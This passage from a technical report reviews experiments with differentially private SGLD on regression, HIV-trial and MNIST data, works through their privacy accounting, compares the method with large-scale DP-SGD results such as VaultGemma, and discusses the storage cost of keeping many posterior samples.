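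Another simulation used clipped SGLD for least-squares regression with 20 input variables. At 1/γ = 10⁻⁴, the root mean squared error was 1.84 with 3,000 training points, 1.60 with 4,000 and 1.50 with 5,000. Noise in the data keeps this error from falling below 1. At 1/γ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, the error exceeded 2.2 in all three cases. In this report's notation, T = n/γ, so the lower noise level corresponds to T = 0.3 to 0.5 and the higher one to T = 1.5 to 2.5. The ordinary posterior (T = 1) lies between the lower level, where accuracy was acceptable, and the higher one, where it was poor.

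Ge and colleagues also ran tests on two real datasets, with 20 repetitions each. The first covers 2,139 patients from an HIV trial, and the task was to predict immune cell counts about 20 weeks into treatment. The mean error was 0.7491 without noise and 0.7464 and 0.7466 at two moderate noise levels, so the noise did not measurably increase the error. The second is a sample of 3,000 MNIST training images, for which they used a convolutional network with 299,306 weights. Mean accuracy was 97.5% without noise and, at two moderate noise levels, 97.3% (T ≈ 0.06) and 97.1% (T ≈ 0.10).

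These MNIST accuracies look better than those of Zhang and colleagues, with a twentieth of the data, but the privacy was probably much weaker. At the lower noise level, with C = 5, batches of 64 and a learning rate that falls from 0.001 to zero, the privacy parameter of the first step is

5 × √(2 × 48,077 × 0.001)/64 ≈ 0.77.

Averaging χ from their Theorem 2 over the schedule gives about 0.37, so μ² ≈ 2 × (64/3,000)² × 0.37 × K ≈ 0.00034K. A run of 3,000 steps, or 64 epochs, reaches μ ≈ 1, which is ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ under replacement adjacency. By then the learning rates sum to only 2, compared with 1,055 in the MNIST run of Zhang and colleagues, and we would not expect 97% accuracy after so little training. With 30,000 steps the sum is 20, but ε is about 18 because each record in such a small dataset enters so many batches.

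Ge and colleagues compare runs at different noise levels with a noise-free baseline that also clips gradients. They do not compare SGLD with a tuned DP-SGD run at the same μ, so their experiments can't show which is more accurate.

### How far DP-SGD has moved on

Research on DP-SGD has moved to much harder tasks. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) reports 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with a 40-layer network trained from scratch. It also reports 83.8% on the thousand-class ImageNet dataset at ε = 0.5, after fine-tuning a network pretrained on other images. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model it had trained privately from scratch. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Google described it as about as useful as non-private models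 from roughly five years earlier.

The neural-network experiments with DP-SGLD described here use handwritten digits, house numbers, small tabular datasets and a frozen image network with two trainable layers. The largest fully trained network whose size we could calculate is the dense network of Zhang and colleagues, with 2.4 million weights. VaultGemma is about 400 times larger. Because DP-SGLD is equivalent to DP-SGD, it could in principle run at larger scale, but none of these studies shows that its samples would remain useful there.

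Storage is a practical obstacle. At four bytes per weight, one copy of the dense network takes 9.6 megabytes, so the 100 copies that Zhang and colleagues kept take about 1 gigabyte, which is manageable. For a model with a billion weights, 100 copies would take 400 gigabytes, and each prediction would need 100 passes through the network. Bayes by Backprop stores only two numbers per weight, and MC Dropout stores a single set of weights.

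Keeping fewer samples, spaced further apart, reduces the storage needed. Sampling only the last layer reduces it much more. With 1,280 input features and ten classes, that layer has 12,810 parameters, and 100 copies take about 5 megabytes.
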